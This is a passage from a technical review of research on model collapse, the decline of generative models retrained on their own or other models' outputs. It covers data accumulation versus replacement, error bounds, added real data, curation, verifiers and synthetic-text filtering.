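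Fine-tuning also differs from pre-training. Shumailov and colleagues expected fine-tuning to change their model only moderately, because each round began with pretrained weights, so the decline they saw is notable. They wrote that they could easily reproduce the decline in larger models without fine-tuning, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. The image studies used networks trained from scratch, so this objection doesn't apply to them, but their networks and datasets were small.

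Full replacement is the least realistic condition, at least for models that learn from the web. Shi and colleagues made one comparison closer to ordinary practice. They trained one model on 32,768 real photographs, then pooled those photographs with 10,000 new real ones and 10,000 synthetic ones and trained another model on 40,000 images chosen at random from the pool. On average, such a sample contains about 32,400 real images, almost as many as before, and 7,600 synthetic ones. FID rose slightly, from 28.0 to 30.8. The synthetic images therefore seem to have done a little harm in a single round, though a difference this small could also be due to chance.

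In most of the runs, models also trained on the previous model's unfiltered output, whereas developers usually filter synthetic data. Filtering can remove gibberish, but it can also remove correct examples that are unusual, which has much the same effect as a low λ.

The experiments give strong evidence that a small model gets worse when it trains only on its predecessor's unfiltered output, with a fixed amount of data. Text and image models both declined within about ten generations, whether they started from pretrained or new weights, and neutral sampling did not prevent it. The rate of decline varied with the dataset and settings, and no experiment showed that every such loop ends in a model with no variety at all.

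A few people do run loops like this. Alemohammad and colleagues cite a 2023 guide to improving Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning it on its own best pictures. Someone who follows such a guide could see attractive images for several rounds while the model loses variety, and would need to check recall or count near-duplicates to notice.

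## Choosing which data to keep

A developer with several generations of training data can replace the old data with the new, accumulate all of it, or accumulate all of it but train on only a sample. Most of the experiments in the previous section replaced the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing with accumulating on three kinds of data, then worked out mathematically why the results differ.

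### Stories, molecules and faces

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on the TinyStories corpus. Each model generated a dataset as large as the original, and the next model trained either on that dataset alone (replacement) or on the original and all the generated data so far (accumulation). With replacement, the loss on unseen stories rose for every model size and at both sampling temperatures, faster at 0.3 than at 1.0. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. In the third generation, a model trained with accumulation wrote a sensible story about a crab that finds a shell, while one trained with replacement wrote an incoherent story in which a mother explains golf in terms of special lumber.

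The accumulating models also had more data, which could have explained their advantage. To test this, the researchers let a purely synthetic dataset grow to the same size. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so dataset size accounts for only part of the difference.

The molecule experiment used a diffusion model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, starting from 40,000 real shapes. The loss stayed roughly constant over eight generations of accumulation. Under replacement, most of the increase in loss came in the first generation without real data, and later generations added little.

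The image experiment used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. When each generation's images replaced the earlier training data, the model eventually produced the same face every time. Adding the new images to the earlier data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Test error kept rising, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses, although they still varied in broader ways.

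Every original photograph of someone with glasses was still in the training set, so sampling drift had not removed them. The more likely cause is learner bias. The network favoured typical faces, and its output then made glasses rarer in the growing dataset. The paper's general claim that accumulation avoids collapse therefore holds better for the stories and molecules than for the faces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier image experiment, with a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

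### Why the error stays bounded

The study's mathematical analysis uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs stay the same in every generation. Each model produces new answers for them, with fresh random noise added, and the next model learns from those answers.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a model that estimates only an average. Suppose every generation adds a batch of the same size, drawn from the latest model. If that model's estimate is m(t − 1), the new batch has an average of m(t − 1) + e(t), where e(t) is a new sampling error. The next estimate is then:

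replace: m(t) = m(t − 1) + e(t)

accumulate: m(t) = [(t − 1) · m(t − 1) + m(t − 1) + e(t)] / t = m(t − 1) + e(t)/t

Under replacement, every error enters at full strength. The errors are independent, so their variances add up, and the expected squared error in generation t is t times the first model's. Under accumulation, the new batch is only one of t batches, so its error enters with a weight of 1/t and adds 1/t² to the variance. The total, relative to the first model, is:

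1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After ten generations, the factor is 10 under replacement and 1.55 under accumulation. The same factors apply to linear regression. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe proved the growth under replacement in *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024), and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the argument to prove the bound under accumulation. With d inputs, T examples per generation and noise of variance σ², the first model's excess error (the part above the unavoidable noise) is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Multiplying this by the factor for a later generation gives that model's excess error.

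The bound depends on the batches being the same size. If later batches are smaller than the original dataset, the factor can be higher, but Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that it never exceeds two for estimating an average.

This result is reassuring but limited. Without new real data, no later model in this theory is better on average than the first, because synthetic data add noise and no information. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who ignored all the synthetic batches and retrained on the original data would keep the factor at exactly one. Accumulation is therefore a good rule for someone who can't tell real data from synthetic, but the bound gives no reason to add synthetic data on purpose.

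### How general the bound is

Linear regression is far simpler than a language model. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) shows that the same two factors hold for many ways of fitting exponential families, the class of models in the one-data-point study. The result covers logistic regression, which has the same form as the last layer of a language model. The factors also apply to the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution.

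The bound of π²/6 limits the loss of efficiency: at worst, the model is as accurate as one trained on about 61% of the original real data. If a loop starts with 1,000 real examples, its later models are, on average, at least as accurate as a model trained on about 608 of them.

Their proof fixes the number of generations and lets the size of each batch grow without limit, so it doesn't show how large a laboratory's batches must be for a given number of generations. *When Models Don't Collapse* addresses this for maximum likelihood by proving that, with high probability, the distance between the fitted and true parameters is at most a constant times √(log d / n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the batch size. The bound does not get worse in later generations, provided n meets the slowly growing requirement described earlier.

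The theorem needs three kinds of condition near the true parameters:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Regularity | Different parameters give different distributions, and all of these distributions allow the same set of outcomes |
| Smoothness | A small change in the parameters changes the fit gradually |
| Information | The data constrain every parameter, so that no direction of change leaves the fit unaffected |

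*When Models Don't Collapse* argues that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. For example, a language model gives every possible next word some probability. The information condition is less plausible for large networks, because their weights can usually change in many directions with almost no effect on the output.

In one of the paper's counterexamples, where these conditions fail, the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though its training set still includes all the original data. These counterexamples are artificial, and nobody has shown that language models behave this way. But they do rule out the claim that accumulating data is safe for every model that learns well from real data.

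### Training on a fixed budget

Accumulation takes a lot of computation. If training on each batch takes one unit, ten generations take 10 units under replacement or the subsample rule, and 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units under accumulation.

Kazdan and colleagues compared the three rules on multivariate bell curves, on kernel density estimation (which builds a smooth distribution by placing a small bump on each data point) and on language-model fine-tuning. Replacement led to collapse in all three settings, and accumulation kept the test loss stable. With subsampling, the test loss got worse slowly.

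It is less clear whether this slow decline ever ends. Dey and Donoho simulated a million subsampling loops for 100 generations, using the median to estimate the centre of a bell curve. The error seemed to level off above the value for accumulation, but they could not tell whether it had stopped growing. For a simple average, we can extend the calculation above by accounting for the examples that successive samples share. With large batches, this gives a limit of π²/2 − 2, or about 2.93.

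| Expected squared error relative to the first model | Generation 2 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| Replace, with a synthetic dataset that grows by one batch per generation | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Subsample | 1.75 | 2.65 | 2.9 | 2.93 |
| Accumulate | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

When estimating an average, subsampling loses some accuracy but takes less than a fifth of the computation needed to train on the whole store over ten generations. The loss is greater for rare items, because the tenth model is trained on only about one in ten of the real examples, although its sample may include synthetic copies of the others. A rare item left out of that sample stays in the store, so a later model can still learn it, which is impossible when each generation's data replaces the last.

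### When more data stop helping

*Strong Model Collapse* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about mixed data. It finds that even when only 1% of the data is synthetic, a larger training set can fail to improve the model. Its theory covers a single round of regression, not a chain of models trained on each other's output.

Estimating an average shows how such a small share can matter. Suppose 1% of the examples come from a source whose average is wrong by one standard deviation. This shifts the estimate by 0.01 standard deviations however many examples there are, which adds 0.0001 to the squared error. With 1,000 examples, sampling alone adds 0.001, so the shift is hard to notice. With a million examples, sampling adds only 0.000001, so the total squared error is about 100 times what it would be with real data alone.

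Whether this counts as collapse depends on the comparison. The model trained on a million examples is still more accurate than the one trained on 1,000, and an error of 0.01 standard deviations may be too small to matter. But the developer gains almost nothing from collecting more of the same mixture, which is a serious problem if they plan to improve models by using larger datasets.

*Strong Model Collapse* supported its theory with experiments, including one on a small GPT-2 model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of pre-training at a much larger scale and found that the result depends on the kind of synthetic text. Mixing rephrased natural text with the original kind did not harm performance at the scales the paper considers foreseeable, but adding textbook-style synthetic text often did, even when most of the mixture was natural. This fits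 the theory, which emphasizes how far the synthetic source differs from the real one, although we can't learn from a single round what happens when the errors pass through several models.

### Adding new real data without labels

The π²/6 bound assumes that no real data arrive after the first generation. On the web, people keep writing, and a developer usually collects their text together with models' text without knowing which is which. Several studies from 2026 analyse this case. Let *a* be the share of real data in each new batch, and suppose the developer keeps every batch and treats all examples alike. The error of an estimated average then changes as follows:

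error(t) = (1 − a/t) · error(t − 1) + e(t)/t

If *a* is zero, this is the accumulate rule from before. If *a* is above zero, each generation removes a little of the old error, and the error eventually goes to zero. Amin and colleagues derive the exact variance for every value of *a*. Calculating it step by step gives these squared errors relative to the first model:

| Real share of each new batch | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
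|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| 1% | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 10% | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With 10% real data, the models get worse before they get better, and generation 24 is the first to beat the original. A laboratory that stopped after ten generations would conclude that the loop does harm, even though it counts as a success under the theorem about the long run.

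When real data make up more than half of each batch, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of examples, just as it does with real data alone. When the real share, *a*, is below half, the squared error falls only as 1/N^(2a). Turgeman and Tirer calculate that halving it takes 32 times as much data when *a* is 10%, and about 10^15 times as much when *a* is 1%.

By one calculation, a perfect detector of synthetic data would make estimates much more accurate. In a pool of a million examples where each new batch is 90% synthetic, about 100,000 examples are real, and the detector would identify them. Without it, an estimate from the pool is only about as accurate as one from 100 real examples.

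A developer who knows what share of each batch is real, but not which examples are, can recover part of this loss. Amin and colleagues suggest giving the original batch a weight of one and each later batch a weight of *a*. With 10% real data, this lowers the tenth model's relative error from 1.12 to about 0.92. A perfect detector of real examples would lower it to 0.53.

Keeping old data also matters when new real data arrive. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) studies a loop that discards each training set after use. If the training sets stay the same size, the models never become better than the first on average. When 10% of each training set is real, the squared error settles at about 5.3 times the first model's, and when half is real, at about 1.3 times. The error goes to zero only if the training sets keep growing.

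### From averages to general models

Estimating an average is a very easy task, so it is useful to have a more general result. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study the same accumulating loop for almost any kind of generative model. They describe the model by a number p, such that training it on n real examples gives a distance from the truth of at most a constant times 1/n^p. In the loop, the distance in generation t is then at most about:

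constant / t^(the smaller of p and a)

For an average, p is 1/2. Squaring the distance then gives the same rates as before, and the rate still changes when half of each batch is real. A model that learns more slowly can keep its usual rate with a smaller share of real data. If p is 0.1, for example, the bound improves as quickly with 20% real data as with only real data.

The theorem's main assumption is that the model would approach the true source of its data at this rate whatever that source was, even a mixture of human text and earlier models' text. This excludes any bias in the learner that persists as the dataset grows, such as a tendency to leave out glasses. Wang and colleagues support the theory with experiments on image generators and language models. They also show that if the real data come from a source with a constant bias, the loop converges to that biased source.

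The loop can converge to the truth even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Turgeman and Tirer give an exact criterion for a bell curve. For each generation, the fraction of the new batch that is real is multiplied by the batch's share of the whole pool. The loop converges to the truth if and only if the sum of these products over all generations is infinite.

When batches stay the same size, each new batch's share of the pool falls roughly as 1/t. A real share of 1/ln(t + 2) then meets the criterion, but a real share of 1/√t does not. If each new batch is as large as the existing pool, its share stays at one half, and both schedules meet the criterion. A developer who collects data at an accelerating rate can therefore let the real share fall faster and still get convergence in the long run.

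Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 photographs. Whenever new batches contained some real images, every later model scored better than the first on FID, the image-quality measure described earlier. With only synthetic images added, FID never improved but stayed within limits. Higher shares of synthetic images gave worse results throughout, as the theory predicts. But when the synthetic share was large, FID eventually stopped improving even though new batches still included real images. Turgeman and Tirer suspect that the simple training method and the small model caused this. A persistent learner bias would have the same effect.

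### When minimising error preserves a mistake

Amin and colleagues also found a task in which new real data are not enough. The model has to learn a threshold on a line, where points below the threshold are labelled 0 and points above it are labelled 1. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the threshold that matches the most training labels. If more than half of the new labels come from earlier models, the error can stop falling.

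Suppose the true threshold is 0.50 but the first model places it at 0.52. If 60% of new labels come from the model, then about 60 of every 100 new examples between 0.50 and 0.52 have the wrong label. The threshold that disagrees with the fewest labels is still near 0.52, so the next model makes the same mistake and passes it on. More data doesn't correct this, because it makes it more likely that most labels in that range are wrong.

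This seems to contradict the result of Wang and colleagues, which holds for any constant share of real data above zero. The two results differ because of what each model can represent. A model that learns probabilities would learn that 40% of labels in the gap are correct and would reproduce that share. The next batch would then contain more correct labels, and the error would gradually shrink. A classifier that must give one answer always gives the majority label, so the correct share falls from 40% to 0%. Similarly, a learner that always picks the most probable hypothesis turns a weak preference into a strong one.

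The mistake can be corrected if the developer has kept the earlier models. Amin and colleagues prove that other algorithms, which can use the earlier models as well as the data, can reach zero error for any synthetic share below 100%. Wherever an earlier model is right, its labels agree with the real ones, so disagreement among the labels shows where it is wrong. These algorithms ignore limits on computation, so they show what is possible but are not yet practical.

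*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a similar problem in statistical pipelines that select variables before fitting a model. The experiment used a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. When each generation's labels came from the previous model, the selection step chose variables that differed more and more from those it chose with real labels. Predictions got worse even when the final model was trained on real labels, because it could not use variables that the selection step had dropped. Accumulating data helps only if the relevant variables still rank above the others in the pooled data. If the synthetic labels have reversed that ranking, a larger sample makes the selection step more likely to choose the wrong variables.

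### How much human data a large vocabulary needs

The rates above all describe average error, which can hide errors on rare items. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (*Preventing Model Collapse*, 2026) ask how much human data an accumulating loop needs if the measure of error is sensitive to errors on rare items. Their model assigns probabilities to n possible outputs and has a sampling temperature. Each round of training can add a small error to each probability.

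Earlier work on this loop measured error by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two lists of probabilities, which is misleading when there are many possible outputs. Suppose one model uses only the first half of a 10,000-word vocabulary and another uses only the second half, and each gives equal probability to every word it uses. The two models have no words in common, but the Euclidean distance between them is just 0.02. The Fisher-Rao distance, which Marchi and colleagues use instead, is at its maximum of π/2 whenever two models share no words, regardless of vocabulary size.

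One of their conditions is that the ratio of human to synthetic data, multiplied by the probability of the rarest item in human data, must be larger than the training error. In other words, human data must supply the rarest item faster than training errors remove it. This is close to the earlier rule that an item with probability p needs about 1/p fresh examples per generation.

The full bound is much more demanding. For the error to shrink in proportion to 1/n, the Euclidean analysis suggests that a human-to-synthetic ratio proportional to n is enough, while the Fisher-Rao analysis calls for a ratio that grows slightly faster than n^2.5. Ignoring constants, a list of n = 1,000 items would need about 1,000 human examples per synthetic one by the first estimate and more than 30 million by the second.

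No developer could meet such a requirement. Marchi and colleagues call this the minimum amount of human data, but they prove only that it is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Their work is more useful as evidence that the earlier guarantee was too weak for large vocabularies than as a guide to how much data to collect.

### Which disagreements are real

| Result | Main assumption | Quantity measured | Verdict |
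|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues; Dey and Donoho | All data stay, and no new real data arrive | Average error relative to the first model | Stays below 1.64 times |
| *When Models Don't Collapse* | The same, with smooth models that the data fully constrain | Distance from the true parameters | Stays small, but can become large by the second model without these conditions |
| Kazdan and colleagues, subsampling | Fixed-size samples from all data | Test loss | Gets worse slowly |
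| *Strong Model Collapse* | A constant share comes from a fixed, faulty source | Improvement as the dataset grows | Can stop |
| Turgeman and Tirer; Wang and colleagues | New real data keep arriving, and models have no lasting bias | Distance from the truth in the long run | Goes to zero, very slowly if the real share is small |
| Amin and colleagues, classification | Most new labels are synthetic, and the model gives one answer | Share of wrong answers | Can stop falling |
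| Marchi and colleagues | Training errors persist, and the vocabulary is large | A distance that is sensitive to rare items | A very high human share is sufficient |

Some of these verdicts differ only because the papers define collapse differently, so no experiment could settle the disagreement. In the accumulating loop without new real data, the tenth model has 1.55 times the error of the first and 15.5 times the error of a model trained on equally many real examples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that this loop avoids collapse because the error is bounded. Bakshi and Chakraborty define collapse as any long-run error above the first model's, so by their definition the same loop collapses. It also counts as collapse by the standard of *Strong Model Collapse*, because adding data brings no improvement.

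*Strong Model Collapse* and Wang and colleagues disagree because they make different assumptions about the source of synthetic data. Both allow a constant share of synthetic data, but *Strong Model Collapse* assumes that its source never improves, while Wang and colleagues assume that each batch comes from a better model than the last. A developer can investigate which assumption is closer to the truth by measuring whether the newest model's output is closer to human data than its predecessor's. Web text probably contains both kinds of synthetic data, because old models' output stays online while new models add to it.

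The disagreement over whether accumulation is always safe also comes from different assumptions about how smoothly the model responds to data and whether it can represent uncertainty. These assumptions are harder to check in a large network. Glasses disappeared from generated faces, which suggests that the assumptions under which accumulation is safe can fail in ordinary models as well as in specially constructed examples.

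The results also differ in time horizon. In the tenth generation, the schedule that satisfies Turgeman and Tirer's criterion has a real share of 40%, and the one that fails it has 32%. A laboratory would struggle to tell the two apart, and the difference would take thousands of generations to become large. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) considers real training runs, which have few generations and a fixed supply of real data. It recommends measuring how a model responds to one round of retraining and then counting rare items exactly, because bell-curve approximations miss the moment when the last copy disappears.

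## Selecting which outputs train the next generation

Most of the loops described so far trained each model on its predecessor's outputs without selecting among them. In practice, people post the pictures they like best, and developers discard answers that fail a test. This selection, known as curation, adds a step to the transition. After the current model generates outputs, someone selects which ones the next model learns from.

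### Choosing one output from several

Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset contains pictures that users picked this way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on such picks.

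They give each output x a reward r(x), which measures how much the person choosing likes it. The current model produces K outputs, and the person picks one with a probability proportional to e^r(x). This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, extended to K options. The next model then learns the distribution of the picks exactly. If K is very large, this gives a simple update:

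new probability of x = old probability of x · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the old model's outputs)

Dividing by the average makes the probabilities add up to one. Population geneticists describe natural selection with the same equation, where e^r is fitness.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are of a type that people favour by a factor of two. The odds of that type start at 1 to 99 and double every generation, so after ten generations they are 1,024 to 99, or about 91%. Selection is weaker when people choose from fewer outputs, because a favoured output is often missing from the options. Applying the choice rule step by step gives these shares:

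| Outputs to choose from | Share after 5 generations | Share after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 16% |
| 4 | 10% | 56% |
| Very many | 24% | 91% |

These figures assume unlimited samples. In a finite training set, sampling drift can still remove a favoured item while it is rare. An item with a single copy and a twofold advantage has about a 20% chance of dying out, by the same kind of calculation used for the survival times of rare items.

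### Higher reward and less variety

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is an output's reward, rises in every generation by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Selection therefore improves a model only while its outputs differ in reward, and it gradually removes those differences. In the limit, every output has the highest reward that the first model could reach. In this theory, outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, but with finite samples, drift would eventually remove most of them.

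After t rounds, curation has multiplied each probability by e^(t·r), apart from the rescaling. Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leads to the same formula. RLHF trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and t rounds of curation correspond to a penalty of strength 1/t. People who share their favourite pictures can therefore unintentionally train later models towards their taste, much as deliberate preference training can amplify a persona.

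The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500, using a classifier's scores as the reward. When the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model's output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more unequal.

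Adding real data in every generation changes the equilibrium. If a share *a* of each training set is real, the rest comes from selected outputs, and K is very large, the favoured type in the example settles at these levels:

| Real share of each training set | Long-run share of a type with a real frequency of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 25% | 51% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

While the favored type is rare, selection doubles its share of the synthetic data, so making more than half of the training data real is enough to keep that type from taking over. Any amount of real data preserves the other types, but it doesn't return the model to the original distribution, because selection distorts the synthetic data in every generation.

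When a third of the training data was synthetic, the CIFAR-10 classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues prove that such a loop can move only a limited distance from the real data if there are fewer than 1/(K − 1) synthetic examples for each real one, where K is the number of outputs to choose from. With four outputs, the proof applies only if synthetic data makes up less than a quarter of the training set.

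They also loosen Bertrand and colleagues' condition for reusing real data without curation. Under the new condition, the permitted ratio of synthetic to real data rises without limit as the architecture's best possible fit to the real data approaches perfection. This agrees with the earlier bell-curve example.

The people who select may have unusual tastes or bad intentions. Ferbach and colleagues note that one set of rated images comes with a warning that its raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies attackers who choose images to steer the retraining loop. On CIFAR-10, adding real data brought the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack.

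### When a company and its users both select

A company may filter its model's outputs before training, while its users decide which outputs to share. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) models this as a loop with two curators, the model's owner and the public. The owner picks from a pool of outputs according to its own reward, and the new model trains on the picks. The public then picks from the new model's outputs according to a different reward, and its picks join the data for the next round.

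The theory assumes that both parties choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, that their rewards never change and that each model learns its selected data perfectly. It also assumes that the original data shrink to a negligible share of the total. The long-run outcome depends on whether the two parties have the same favourites, meaning the outputs to which each gives its highest reward:

| Favourites of the owner and the public | Outputs that survive |
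|---|---|
| Identical | The shared favourites |
| Partly the same | Only the favourites that both share |
| Entirely different | Among the owner's favourites, those the public likes best |

Falahati and colleagues' results for partial overlap show that disagreement leaves only the outputs both parties agree on, a smaller set than either party's favourites. These results don't support their conclusion that some disagreement may be needed to keep variety.

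When the owner and the public have entirely different favourites, the outcome is also hard to derive from the choice rule. If both parties' picks feed into the next round and the pools are large, each full round multiplies an output's relative probability by e^(owner's reward + public's reward), whichever party picks first. Suppose the owner's favourite has a reward of 1 for the owner and 0 for the public, the public's favourite has the reverse, and a third output has 0.9 for both. The third output, though neither party's favourite, gains on each of the others by a factor of about 2.2 per round and comes to dominate.

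An experiment with GPT-2 was inconclusive. The owner and the public preferred sentences of different lengths, and when their ranges didn't overlap, the model's sentences settled at around four words. The public wanted five or six words, but the paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The result is a compromise if the first range is correct, but it agrees with the theory if the second is. The owner also selected more strictly, keeping 1,000 of 10,000 sentences at the start while the public kept 1,000 of 2,000, so going first was not its only advantage.

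The paper's impossibility theorem says that if the two sets of favourites differ, no loop of this kind can have all of these properties:

- Each party's separate favourites keep a share of the output that stays above zero.
- Swapping the owner's and the public's rewards leaves the outcome unchanged.
- The outcome doesn't depend on the first model's distribution, as long as that model can produce every output.

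In the outcomes Falahati and colleagues describe, the loop loses variety whenever the parties disagree, even if the designer gives up equal influence or independence from the starting point instead. They nonetheless describe designers as choosing which of these three properties to give up. A constant share of real data could preserve variety, but their theory excludes it by assumption.

Treating the public as one party with one reward hides disagreements among users, including cases where a minority's favourite outputs are ones the majority dislikes. The theory also includes only one model owner, whereas scraped text comes from many companies' models. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller theory would need more parties and preferences that change in response to the models.

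### Checking answers before training

When people select pictures, they pass on their taste to the next model. A verifier that checks answers against the truth can add information that the model lacks. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studies one round of this process, in which a generator answers many questions, a verifier selects which answers to keep, and a new model trains on those.

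Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. For questions with two possible answers, correct answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as:

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues call the right-hand side the breakdown point. They prove that, with unlimited data and a simple linear classifier, the new model matches the best possible classifier when the share of wrong answers is below this point, and always gives the opposite answer when the share is above it. If 60% of answers are wrong and there is no verifier, the breakdown point is 50% and training fails. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the breakdown point to 75%, and two thirds of the answers it keeps are correct. The verifier therefore doesn't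 have to be perfect, or even able to produce the right answers itself.

One test of the idea used a task with exact answers, computing the eigenvalues of small matrices. The generator, trained on 200,000 examples, was correct to within 1% on 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was correct only 19.2% of the time, so its own probabilities did not reliably identify the good answers it produced.

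A new model trained on ten million unverified answers did worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model began to outperform the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. The simple theory was right that better verification helps, but it did not give the exact threshold, since the generator's error rate was about 0.80.

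The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise news, using an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with human summaries. The model then summarised all of the articles, and they kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Training on these gave better results than training on all the human summaries. The method still needs the human summaries to make the selection.

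Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, but as a verifier it selected summaries no better than random choice. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between the verifier's errors and the generator's. The breakdown point takes this correlation into account, and a developer can estimate the breakdown point from a small set of checked answers before training.

One good round doesn't guarantee a good tenth generation, so repeated rounds need a further argument. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) presents a theory in which models keep improving towards an optimal one. The theory doesn't assume a particular type of model, but it makes a strong assumption about how well each one learns. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that retraining avoids collapse when an external verifier, either a person or a better model, supplies information.

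### Models that check themselves

In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove the external verifier. Each model filters its own outputs by its internal confidence scores, and the next model trains on what remains. They prove that without this filtering, error grows exponentially unless there is enough real data, and that self-verification alone can prevent collapse even when every generation trains only on synthetic data. The guarantee for language models holds only under certain conditions.

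When a model verifies its own outputs, the filter can't add facts about the real source or restore a rare item that the model no longer produces. Filtering can still be useful if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, because removing low-confidence outputs keeps errors from reaching the next generation. Fu and colleagues can therefore be right that such a loop stays stable, even without new information about the source.

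Selecting outputs by the model's confidence can also reward typical outputs. If a filter weights each output by its probability raised to the power 0.1, the curation update raises every probability to the power 1.1, which is the sharpening described earlier.

Experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection helps when the inputs contain new information. It failed on eigenvalues, where the model chose among its own answers to the same problem. On news summaries, a model trained on the examples to which the generator assigned the highest probability outperformed the generator. The generator selected from a much larger set of articles than it had trained on, and Feng and colleagues say these articles supplied the new information.

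Information can also come from a test that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment, such as running a program it has written. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that loops tend to narrow without a persistent external signal. Where no exact test exists, it recommends a reference that stays fixed as the student changes, such as a teacher model or a set of rules.

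Training changes a model's confidence scores. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) notes that training a model on its own labels has long been known to make it overconfident, and finds that one remedy, a modified training objective called focal loss, leaves a self-trained model underconfident. A single rescaling of the scores can correct most of that underconfidence. A filter with a fixed cut-off, such as 90% confidence, could therefore become looser or stricter from one generation to the next. Keeping a fixed percentage of top-scoring outputs would avoid much of this problem if the scores still rank the outputs correctly.

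*ForTIFAI* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to Fu and colleagues. According to *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, its training method ignores words that the model already predicts with high confidence, which lets the model train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before it collapses. The method reduces the extra weight that training gives to typical text, while self-verification is meant to remove errors. Which works better may depend on whether lost variety or wrong answers are the bigger problem in a given loop.

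### Filtering out machine-written text

A developer can also select documents by origin, using a detector that estimates whether a person or a model wrote each one. Feng and colleagues mention earlier work that discards synthetic text this way, and Xie and Hu describe proposals to identify it by watermarks, hidden signals that a generator adds to its output. A less strict method is resampling, in which the developer draws documents at random but gives more weight to those that a person probably wrote.

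As in verification, the benefit depends on the ratio between the rates at which the filter keeps wanted and unwanted documents. If 10% of a pool is human writing and the filter keeps 90% of human documents and 30% of synthetic ones, the human share rises to 25%. If the filter keeps both kinds at the same rate, the share stays at 10%. Measurements on web text are needed to determine whether real detectors are accurate enough.

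A detector estimates whether a document is synthetic, not whether it is correct, so it may discard the correct synthetic answers that Feng and colleagues found useful and keep human mistakes. If it also misclassifies unusual human writing as synthetic, it removes part of the tail that the developer wanted to protect.

### When the verifier knows only part of the data

Verification can itself cause collapse if the verifier has seen too little of the real distribution. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that can't pool its records with others and judges synthetic records by their similarity to its own. The hospital then filters out records typical of other hospitals because they look like errors.

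They prove that if every generation keeps the outputs closest to a fixed target, a bell curve's variance falls to zero and its mean moves to the target, even when all earlier data accumulate. The variance falls as a power of the generation number. In one dimension, a short calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the target is the true centre, samples are unlimited, and selection leaves a fraction b of the variance in each new batch. With equal batches, generation t changes the variance of the whole pool as follows:

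new variance = old variance · (t + b) / (t + 1)

| Outputs kept each generation | Variance after 10 generations | Variance after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 45% | 20% |
| 50% | 14% | 2% |
| 25% | 10% | 1.2% |

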